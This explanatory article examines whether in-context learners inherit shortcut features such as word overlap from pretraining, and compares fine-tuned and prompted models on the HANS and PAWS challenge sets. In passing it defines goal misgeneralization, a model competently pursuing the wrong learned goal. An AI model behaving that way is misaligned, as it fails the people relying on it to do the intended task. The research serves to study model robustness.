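# Do in-context learners avoid shortcut features or inherit them from pretraining?

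## Shortcut features, fine-tuning and in-context learning

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to solve a task using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the data, rather than the features the task's designers intended it to use. Researchers have found it in both image recognition and language. Among language models, it first became notorious in systems that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. In-context learning is a newer and simpler method, in which someone writes a few worked examples into the model's prompt (the text it receives as input) without changing the model itself. Some researchers expected this to prevent shortcuts, because a few examples give the model little opportunity to learn them. Others have still found shortcuts in prompted models.

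*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a toy example. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted shape, it fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

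Position is a *shortcut feature* in this example, meaning a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but isn't what the task asks about. Shape is the *intended feature*, the one the task's designer wants the answer to depend on. The statistical link between a shortcut feature and an example's label, or right answer, is a *spurious correlation*, which holds in one dataset and breaks in another. People would go by shape, but the network couldn't learn from the training pictures that shape was the intended feature. A rule based on position fits those pictures perfectly, and so would a rule that counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

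The usual test doesn't reveal shortcuts either. Researchers normally split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so any spurious correlation in the first is also in the second. Such correlations can arise without anyone making a mistake. Cows mostly do stand on grass, so a network that uses grass to identify cows can do well until it is tested on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and then predicted pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's rate of the disease.

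Unlike the stars and moons, real data usually contain exceptions to the shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, describe spurious correlations as rules that work for the majority of examples but not in general. So the training data often contain some evidence against the shortcut, but not much.

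### Shared words in natural language inference

The standard example in language comes from natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

The best-studied dataset for this task is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took sentences from ten kinds of written and spoken English and asked paid workers to write three new sentences for each: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. That produced 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. An easy way to write a definitely correct sentence is to repeat part of the original. One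 worker changed little in a line about a flight controller who "received" a third transmission from a plane except "received" to "got".

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the MNLI training data for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in 261. A model that answers "entailment" for every such pair is right about 89% of the time without using word order. The 261 exceptions are also weaker evidence against this shortcut than they seem. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" against "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second crude rule about the word "not". Tu and colleagues counted 727 exceptions, which is still under 0.2% of all training pairs.

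Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on the labelled pairs. The shared-words rule easily removes most of the errors on overlapping pairs, and the few that remain do little to make the model learn who did what to whom. A model trained this way can score well on ordinary MNLI test data and still fail on a pair that a child would get right. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that takes "the cat chased the mouse" to entail "the mouse chased the cat". Every word of the second sentence is in the first, so the rule predicts entailment.

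### Test sets that break the link

To catch a model doing this, researchers build a *challenge set*, a test set in which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer on many items. McCoy and colleagues built one for MNLI and called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has 30,000 pairs, made by filling nouns and verbs into 30 sentence templates. The words of the hypothesis always come from the premise. In half of the pairs the premise entails the hypothesis, and in the other half it doesn't, as with "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". So the shared-words rule scores 50%, the same as chance. The researchers also chose nouns that could plausibly play either part, since otherwise a model might reject a hypothesis merely for being odd. (The cat and the mouse would be a doubtful pair on this count.)

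They tested four models, the best of which was BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights that was then the state of the art. Fine-tuned on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test data. On the HANS pairs where "entailment" is the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%, depending on the type of sentence. On the pairs where "entailment" is wrong, it scored between 4% and 16%, and it scored 0% on simple swaps of subject and object. Crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pairs, scoring 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

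McCoy and colleagues do not think BERT simply lacked a grasp of subjects and objects. Other work had shown that it handles subject–verb agreement well, and when they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. Some of that gain may come from memorised templates, because it carried over unevenly to sentence types left out of the added data. Still, the most likely explanation is that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, but training on MNLI did too little to make it use that distinction.

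*UNMASK* (2026), a study of how to discover shortcuts automatically, reran the same experiment and reproduced the result. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs that test plain word overlap. Newer and larger models also rely on spurious correlations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found recent large language models relying on a link between a sentence's grammatical form and its topic area.

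A second dataset and challenge set work along the same lines. QQP (Quora Question Pairs) holds some 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, noticed that only about 1,000 of the pairs consist of exactly the same words, and that 80% of those are true paraphrases. A model can easily conclude that the same words mean the same question. To break the link they wrote a program that swaps words of the same type within a sentence, kept the results that a language model rated as natural English, and had people correct and label them. "Can a bad person become good?" turns into "Can a good person become bad?" The resulting set is PAWS, for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. (It has a second part built from Wikipedia; the part built from QQP is the one that matters here.)

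BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. In this part of PAWS, 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did hardly better than a program that always answered "same meaning". As with HANS, extra training examples closed much of the gap. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% without lowering its accuracy on QQP.

PAWS is harder than HANS, though. Its sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT pretrained on far more text, scored 77.1% on HANS but only 39.5% on PAWS. Doing well on one challenge set is thus weak evidence of doing well on another, even when both target nearly the same shortcut.

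### Two ways to adapt a model

All the failures described so far come from fine-tuned models. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, without explicit instruction in tasks such as inference or paraphrase. *Fine-tuning* then changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them.

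In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed how much GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could do without that second step. For each task they gave the model an instruction in plain English and, in most of their tests, some labelled examples, and the model continued the text. Each labelled example in the prompt is a *demonstration*. GPT-3's prompts had room for 10 to 100 of them on most tasks. Using a model through demonstrations, without changing its weights, is *in-context learning*. A prompt with an instruction but no demonstrations is *zero-shot*. A *prompted model* here means one used in either of these ways.

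Here is a short prompt for natural language inference, simplified to two answers:

```
Does the first sentence imply the second? Answer yes or no.

The actors that danced saw the author. / The actors saw the author. => yes
The doctors visited the lawyer. / A banker resigned on Monday. => no
The cat chased the mouse. / The mouse chased the cat. =>
```

The model's continuation after the last arrow is its answer. Both demonstrations are correct under the intended rule, but they also fit the shared-words rule, since the pair that shares its words gets "yes" and the pair that doesn't gets "no". Demonstrations are *underspecified* when two rules explain them equally well, and something other than the demonstrations must then determine which rule the model follows.

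Brown and colleagues left open whether a prompted model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. They did expect prompting to help with shortcuts, because a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may learn to exploit that dataset's quirks, while a prompted model never trains on one. In a parenthetical remark about zero-shot prompts, however, they made an exception for spurious correlations that occur very broadly in the pretraining text.

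### The gap, and what it hides

To compare fine-tuned and prompted models, one wants a number for how much a model depends on a shortcut. The obvious candidate is the *gap*:

gap = accuracy on ordinary test data − accuracy on the challenge set

BERT scores 90.5 on QQP and 33.5 on PAWS, a gap of 57 points. A model that used only the intended feature should have a gap near zero if the two sets are otherwise equally hard.

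A small gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and on shifted data (data gathered under different conditions) doesn't imply that the model uses the intended feature. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The first has the smaller gap, at 5 points against 14, but the second is more accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues instead fit a trend across many standard models to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, then measure how far a model lies above that trend. They warn that a change to a model can improve this robustness score while lowering both accuracies, which makes the change useless. The plain gap can likewise shrink while both accuracies fall.

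Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on one familiar question-answering dataset and 15 unfamiliar ones. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context learner by more than 10 points on the familiar dataset, but the two did about equally well on the others. The in-context learner's smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets therefore reflects its lower score on the familiar one.

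In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random scores 50% on each of two balanced yes-or-no tests, so its gap is zero and it looks free of shortcuts. With MNLI and HANS, the gap is even negative. MNLI has three labels, so random picks score 33%. HANS has two, because McCoy and colleagues count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed". Random picks among the three labels are then right on a third of the entailed pairs and two thirds of the others, which averages to 50% and makes the gap minus 17 points. According to *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tests that includes QQP, 63% of QQP pairs are not paraphrases. In PAWS the share is about 69%, so a program that always answers "different" also has a negative gap, of minus 6 points.

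| Model | Ordinary data (%) | Challenge set (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT fine-tuned on QQP (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.5 (QQP) | 33.5 (PAWS) | 57.0 |
| Always "different meaning" | 63 (QQP) | 69 (PAWS) | −6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI (*UNMASK*) | 84.6 (MNLI) | 52.4 (HANS) | 32.2 |
| Random pick among three labels | 33 (MNLI) | 50 (HANS) | −17 |
| RoBERTa-large, zero-shot (Utama and colleagues) | 51.1 (MNLI) | 62.6 (HANS) | −11.5 |

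The last row is a real prompted model. Its negative gap is due in good part to its poor performance on MNLI. Random guessing would get a better gap, even though the model does better than chance on both sets.

Reporting both accuracies alongside the gap, and the accuracy on each half of the challenge set, mostly solves this problem. On HANS, a model that follows the shared-words rule scores near 100% on the entailed pairs and near 0% on the non-entailed pairs. A model that picks one of the three labels at random scores about 33% and 67%, and a model that uses the intended feature does well on both.

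### Two questions about prompted models

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), divides the shortcuts of prompted models into "acquired" ones, which a model takes from the demonstrations, and "instinctive" ones, which it has whatever the demonstrations show. Experimenters usually study the acquired kind by deliberately putting a shortcut, called a *planted shortcut*, into the demonstrations. An instinctive shortcut that comes from pretraining is an *inherited shortcut*. Song and colleagues suspect that an instinctive preference makes it easier for a model to acquire the matching shortcut from its prompt. In the cat-and-mouse prompt above, for example, the demonstrations allow both rules, so the model's *prior*, its preference among possible rules before it sees any examples, could determine which one it follows. A consistent preference for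 one of two equally supported features is a *feature bias*. When a model has learned a goal to pursue and competently pursues the wrong one in a new situation, this is called *goal misgeneralization*.

The two questions are whether a prompted model learns shortcuts from its demonstrations and whether it already has shortcuts before it sees any examples.

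## The argument that a few examples cannot teach a shortcut

The idea that prompting protects against shortcuts goes back to the paper that introduced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues gave shortcuts as one of three reasons to avoid fine-tuning. They wrote that the potential to exploit spurious correlations "fundamentally grows" with the expressiveness of the model (roughly, how complicated a rule it can represent) and the narrowness of its training data. By this argument, fine-tuning is risky because it trains a large model on a narrow task.

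That is a criticism of fine-tuning, and their claims for prompting are weaker. They say only that prompts with demonstrations have a "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution". They list avoiding spurious correlations as an advantage of zero-shot prompts alone, and they exclude correlations that are very common in the pretraining text. They also didn't fine-tune GPT-3, so they had no comparison of the two methods on the same model.

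Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, came closer to the claim. Their opinion paper is mostly about another remedy, adding or removing training examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. In their toy sentiment dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good". One could balance the pairs too, but balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that models need some of these correlations as defaults, for example that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

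So they suggest moving away from large-scale fine-tuning. With only a few examples, models might not learn some of the correlations that annotators introduce, "as they will not be exposed to many of them to begin with". They caution that a few examples may still pass on some spurious correlations, and that a model may pick up others in pretraining. They think the first problem is less serious when the model's weights stay fixed, as with in-context learning, but they offer no experiment on this.

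### The four premises

Neither paper says outright that a few examples cannot teach a shortcut. Put together, though, their remarks suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Fine-tuned models get their shortcuts from the task's training data.
2. A few demonstrations carry too little evidence to establish a shortcut.
3. A prompted model therefore falls back on its prior.
4. That prior does not favour the shortcut.

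If all four are true, prompted models should avoid the shortcuts that fine-tuned models learn.

The first premise is largely right. In MNLI the shared-words rule gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it applies to. A narrower version, which applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, is right for 95% of the 1,346 such training pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted. But the data are not the only cause, because what a model brings to the data matters in fine-tuning too. Of the four models they trained on MNLI, the one that received each sentence together with its grammatical structure did markedly better than two of the others on some of the non-entailed HANS pairs.

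The training data also contain evidence against the shortcut, and fine-tuned models learn from that evidence. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. The models learned slowly from these rare high-overlap pairs, however. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A large training set thus teaches models the shortcut and, with enough training, partly corrects it, whereas a prompt with 16 demonstrations may contain no evidence for or against the shortcut.

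### What 16 demonstrations can contain

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of the data, and someone picks 16 demonstrations at random. Each has a 0.9 chance of fitting the shortcut, so the chance that all of them do is

0.9^16 ≈ 0.19

About one prompt in five therefore contains no counterexample, meaning a demonstration for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A training set of 1,000 examples contains about 100 counterexamples, and the chance that it contains none is negligible. More reliable shortcuts are harder to catch with either method:

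| Shortcut agrees with the label on | Chance of no counterexample in 16 demonstrations | Expected counterexamples in 16 demonstrations | Expected counterexamples in 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the data | 19% | 1.6 | 100 |
| 95% of the data | 44% | 0.8 | 50 |
| 99% of the data | 85% | 0.16 | 10 |

The shared-words rule is an even more extreme case because it applies to so few pairs. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs. A random draw of 16 pairs has a 91% chance of including no such pairs, and only about a 1% chance of including one that contradicts the rule. Pairs that share most of their words may carry some weaker evidence. A typical MNLI prompt therefore contains almost no evidence for the shared-words rule, which is consistent with premise 2, but also almost no evidence against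 it.

Premise 2 is less secure when the shortcut appears in the demonstrations. In a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, a feature unrelated to the labels would fit all 16 demonstrations by chance only once in 65,536 prompts. If all 16 fit the shortcut, that is strong evidence that the feature predicts the label. But the demonstrations can't show whether the labels depend on the shortcut feature or the intended one, since both fit.

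*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes such a case. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, which depends on the bet's expected value. In the demonstrations, every good bet happened to win and every bad one lost, so a model could also get the right answer by looking at the outcome. Smaller models answered more or less at random. Larger ones could use the pattern, and they were consistently wrong on bets where it didn't hold. So a few examples can teach a shortcut, at least when all of them fit it. Premise 2 is defensible only in the weaker form that demonstrations fitting both rules are no evidence for the shortcut *over the intended rule*.

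### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The third premise is about how a model uses such demonstrations. A well-known account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence comes in.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from what pretraining demands. Documents tend to be coherent. A short biography, for instance, typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a *concept*. Now take a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". A model that can infer concepts can work out that these lines share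 the step from name to nationality, and continue with "Polish". When there is a finite list of concepts, the formula is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

with the sum running over all concepts. As examples accumulate, the weight of a wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one, until the right one determines the answer. Xie and colleagues prove this for an artificial kind of pretraining text, produced by a mixture of simple random processes, and for a model that has learned the distribution of that text perfectly. They also trained small networks on such text, and these did learn in context, more accurately with more examples and with longer ones.

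Their proof relies on a condition they call distinguishability, which requires every wrong concept to predict the examples so much worse than the right one that the difference outweighs the noise from prompts not looking like ordinary documents. A shortcut that fits every demonstration violates this condition, and adding more demonstrations of the same sort doesn't reduce its weight.

With only two rules in play, the mathematics is simple. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the probability of a task after some demonstrations as proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to each of their labels. Dividing this quantity for the intended rule by the same quantity for the shortcut gives

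posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability of the intended rule divided by the probability of the shortcut. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the labels under the intended rule divided by their probability under the shortcut.

Suppose the learner expects either rule to be wrong 10% of the time. If both rules predict a demonstration's label, each gives that label a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change, no matter how many such demonstrations the learner sees. If only the intended rule predicts the label, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so one counterexample to the shortcut multiplies the odds for the intended rule by 9.

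Now suppose the model's prior strongly favours the shortcut, with odds of 1 to 100 for the intended rule. One counterexample raises the odds to 9 to 100 and a second to 81 to 100, which still favours the shortcut. A third raises them to 729 to 100, or about 7 to 1 for the intended rule, so this model needs three counterexamples. If the shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of the data, only 21% of random 16-demonstration prompts contain at least three, compared with 63% of 32-demonstration prompts. The number needed also depends on the assumed error rate of each rule, and rises to six if that rate is 30%.

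By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning should be safe. A hundred counterexamples would multiply the odds by 9^100, a 96-digit number, which would overwhelm any reasonable prior. Even the 128 exceptions in MNLI that a crude rule about "not" doesn't explain should be enough. But BERT still followed the shared-words rule, so a lack of evidence can't have been the problem. The slow learning that Tu and colleagues observed is a better explanation. Fan presents fine-tuning and in-context learning as two approximations to the same ideal Bayesian predictor. If both were good approximations, the method with more data would be safer.

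Using few examples therefore does not in itself protect against shortcuts. It limits the evidence both for and against a shortcut, and if the model already favours the shortcut, a prompt without counterexamples leaves that preference in place. The argument has to depend on premise 4.

### Real models are only roughly Bayesian

This argument describes an ideal learner, and language models may not be ideal. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner can't gain knowledge from data it has made up itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have this property. Suppose a model has seen results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. If it invents results for some of the others before predicting the next one, its prediction should on average be the same as if it had invented nothing.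 In experiments on synthetic data with models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, this held when the models generated a little data, but their predictions drifted when they generated more. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Min and colleagues had reported that models do almost as well on classification when the demonstrations have random labels. In response, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels nearly always made predictions worse, provided the model did better than guessing to begin with. They note that the earlier experiments used only 16 demonstrations, and that the effect grows with more demonstrations. Their models could also learn which of two researchers had written a private message, which they could not have learned from pretraining text.

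So demonstrations do teach models about labels, but not in the way the odds formula describes. These models, from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, gave more weight to demonstrations near the end of the prompt. When the labels contradicted a preference from pretraining, performance typically levelled off before the models had fully adopted the new rule, whereas the formula implies that enough counterexamples will overcome any prior that gives the intended rule some chance.

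Newer models can do much better if they reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a set of fictional protein classes, a prior probability for each class, and the chances of each measurement result, then had them update the probabilities as results came in. Without reasoning, the models' answers were far off after a few measurements, but recent models were almost exactly right when they reasoned. So they can do the calculation when the prompt supplies every hypothesis and every number. A prompt with 16 labelled sentence pairs supplies neither, and it may not contain anything that alerts the model to the possibility of the shortcut.

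The objection that models are only roughly Bayesian weakens the argument less than it may seem to. Demonstrations that fit both rules can't favour either one for any learner, Bayesian or not, so the choice must depend on a preference from earlier training or an accident such as the order of the examples. Being only roughly Bayesian changes how many counterexamples a model needs, perhaps from three to ten. If no number is enough, the prior matters more.

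A model closer to the ideal wouldn't solve the problem either. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides the error of in-context learning into two parts. One is the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, which better pretraining can reduce. The other is the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the task, which doesn't depend on the model and shrinks only as the prompt provides more information.

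The objection does show that "prior" describes a language model's preferences only loosely. An ideal learner has the same prior whatever the order of its examples, but a language model's preference may change when the demonstrations are rearranged. A preference that researchers measure with one prompt therefore won't necessarily hold for others.

### Whether the prior favours the shortcut

Neither of the papers behind the argument gives much reason to believe premise 4 in general, and both warn that models may acquire spurious correlations in pretraining. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) also argues that a prompt with around 16 demonstrations leaves most tasks underspecified, so in-context learning can succeed only if the model's bias happens to suit the task or something else in the prompt gives it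 a suitable bias.

In their example, the demonstrations are positive film reviews labelled "1" and negative restaurant reviews labelled "0", so the task could be to classify by sentiment or by topic. Someone might reasonably want either, so a preference for sentiment helps users who want sentiment but is a shortcut when the user wants topic. No single prior can make premise 4 true for every task, so the premise has to be checked feature by feature, as Si and colleagues went on to do.

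The obvious way to supply a better prior is to state the task in words. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a task description as a prior and calculate how many demonstrations it is worth. In their simple numerical task, the learner has to find the weights of five inputs to predict an output. For an ideal learner that has seen no demonstrations, a precise and fully reliable description of the weights is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description belongs to a different task, its value drops to about 4.7. Demonstrations can restore much of the lost value by helping the learner judge whether the description applies.

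The language models tested used precise descriptions far too little when they answered without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal when they reasoned first. So a clear instruction might replace many counterexamples, and premise 4 could be true of a prompt that states the task even if it is false of the same demonstrations alone. But in these experiments the description gave approximate values for the numbers the model needed, and the prompt also stated how precise and reliable the description was. An instruction such as "decide whether the first sentence implies the second" is much vaguer, and it doesn't tell the model to ignore shared words.

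## Large prompted models against small fine-tuned ones

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from three studies from 2022 and 2023, none of which tested the premises separately. The researchers compared large prompted models with mostly much smaller fine-tuned models, and measured how much accuracy each lost on unfamiliar or deliberately difficult data. The prompted models usually lost less. But the two groups also differed in size, pretraining and many other ways, so prompting may not be the reason.

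### GPT-3 on HANS and PAWS

In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison most directly relevant to shortcuts. They mainly used code-davinci-002, a successor to the original GPT-3, because it was the most accurate model on most of the datasets they tried. They prompted it with 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the MNLI training data and tested it on MNLI and HANS, then did the same with QQP and PAWS. They compared it with large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with about 350 million weights each, fine-tuned on MNLI or QQP.

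| Accuracy (%) | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | code-davinci-002, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Gap (points) | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |
| Gap (points) | 51.2 | 49.5 | 9.8 |

The prompted model has a much smaller gap in both cases, and Si and colleagues concluded that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning smaller models. The HANS result supports this less well than the other result, because RoBERTa was more accurate on HANS than the prompted model. The prompted model has the smaller gap only because it scored 11.5 points lower than RoBERTa on MNLI. If it had matched RoBERTa on MNLI with the same HANS score, its gap would have been 13.8 points, larger than RoBERTa's.

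The prompted model scored 34 points higher than RoBERTa on PAWS and only 5.5 points lower on QQP, so its lower accuracy on QQP can't explain its smaller gap between the two. The fine-tuned models' answers mostly matched the shared-words rule, while the prompted model's mostly didn't. It is less clear how well the prompted model understood the sentences, because always answering "different meaning" on PAWS would score about 69%. A model could get close to the prompted model's 73.7% just by being reluctant to call tricky pairs paraphrases. Separate accuracies for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would settle this, but Si and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

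They do give separate accuracies for HANS, which targets the shared-words rule and two narrower versions of it. In one, the shared words must form an unbroken stretch of the premise, as "the lawyer slept" does in "The judge near the lawyer slept". In the other, they must form a complete grammatical unit, as "the doctor called" does in "If the doctor called, the lawyer left".

| Rule that HANS targets | Entailed pairs (%) | Non-entailed pairs (%) |
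|---|---|---|
| Shared words in any order | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Unbroken stretch | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Complete grammatical unit | 87.2 | 42.2 |

The prompted model did well on the first kind of pair, on which the original BERT had failed almost completely. On the other two kinds, it did much better when the rule gave the right answer than when it didn't. The average of 75.3% hides this gap because high scores on entailed pairs offset low scores on the rest. For that reason, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) normally uses only the non-entailed pairs to measure reliance on these rules. Si and colleagues suspect that the remaining shortcuts come from pretraining. If they are right, premise 4 is false for at least two of the three rules, even in the model whose results made prompting look robust.

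Prompting alone didn't produce the good PAWS result either. Si and colleagues gave 16 QQP demonstrations to two other models in the GPT-3 family. text-davinci-001, which has 175 billion weights, scored 72.4% on QQP and 42.4% on PAWS, where it was hardly better than fine-tuned BERT. text-curie-001, which has 6.7 billion weights, scored 40.1% and 32.1%. A program that always answers "same meaning" would score about 37% and 31%, so text-curie-001 had learned almost nothing about the task. Yet its gap between the two datasets, 8.0 points, is smaller than code-davinci-002's 9.8.

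Accuracy also varied with the number of demonstrations. With 4 instead of 16, code-davinci-002 scored 78.2% on QQP and 80.5% on PAWS. With 16, it scored 5.3 points higher on QQP, the ordinary data, and 6.8 points lower on PAWS, the challenge set. The extra demonstrations may have taught the model some of the shortcut, or may just have made it more likely to answer "same meaning". The difference could also be due to chance in which demonstrations the researchers drew.

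The same paper also compares models with similar accuracy on the original test items, which makes their drops in accuracy much easier to interpret. It uses contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test items so that the right answer changes. On film reviews, fine-tuned BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2% after the edits, while code-davinci-002 fell from 94.1% to 93.6%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and code-davinci-002 from 85.5% to 80.0%. The edits don't target one known shortcut, but a model that relied on superficial cues would often get the edited items wrong. So code-davinci-002, when prompted, seems more robust than these fine-tuned models, and not only because it was worse at the original task.

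In their list of limitations, Si and colleagues ask whether the small gap comes from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the model's architecture, but they leave the question open.

### Question answering on unfamiliar text

Awadalla and colleagues ran a broader study of 350 models, which ranged from 11 million to 175 billion weights. The familiar dataset was SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. The unfamiliar datasets included questions about Amazon reviews, newspaper articles, film plots and medical texts. The in-context learners saw one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt.

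To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, the researchers used the method of Taori and colleagues, using the fully fine-tuned models to estimate how scores on unfamiliar data vary with SQuAD scores. The prompted models were well above this trend, so they did better on unfamiliar data than expected of fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. This is better evidence than a small gap between the two scores, because a model can't rise relative to the trend merely by doing badly on SQuAD. But the comparison is with a hypothetical fine-tuned model that is equally mediocre on SQuAD, and the best real one matched the best in-context learner on the unfamiliar datasets.

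Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, larger models weren't noticeably more robust, which suggests that size doesn't fully explain the apparent advantage of large prompted models. GPT models fine-tuned on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16 were better at SQuAD but less robust. Part of the advantage might therefore come from using few examples, whether or not the weights change.

Most prompted models also had no robustness advantage over fine-tuned ones on SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with web search results. None of the 15 datasets is a challenge set for a known shortcut, so the study provides evidence about robustness in general and only indirect evidence about shortcuts. For example, a model may do worse on medical articles because it has learned a shortcut from Wikipedia, or because it doesn't know the medical terms.

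### A slope instead of a gap

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, also used challenge sets, but with a different measure. They compared two sizes of fine-tuned RoBERTa with prompted LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion weights. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with *instruction tuning* (further training on examples of following instructions across many tasks). The tests included MNLI with HANS, QQP with PAWS, and SQuAD with several harder question-answering sets. They drew new demonstrations for every test item, with all labels equally common, and varied the wording of the instruction, so their results depend less on the choice of prompt.

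They plotted each model's score on a challenge set against its score on ordinary data, after adjusting both for chance, and fitted a straight line through the origin for each group of models. If x is the ordinary score and y the challenge score, the slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = Σ xy / Σ x²

with the sums running over the points in the group. A slope of 1 means that the models do equally well on both kinds of data, and a slope of 0 means that everything they gained on ordinary data disappears on the challenge set.

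A model can have a small gap just because it scores close to chance, and the slope avoids this problem. Suppose one model scores 40 points above chance on ordinary data and 20 on the challenge set, while another scores 4 and 2. Their gaps are 20 and 2 points, but both lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. A model that guesses at random scores about zero points above chance on ordinary data, so it hardly affects the slope.

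On all three kinds of task, the prompted models had slopes significantly closer to 1 than RoBERTa's, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA. But a slope below 1 can also mean that the challenge set is harder. SQuAD, for instance, accepts any of three reference answers to a question, while one of the harder sets accepts only one.

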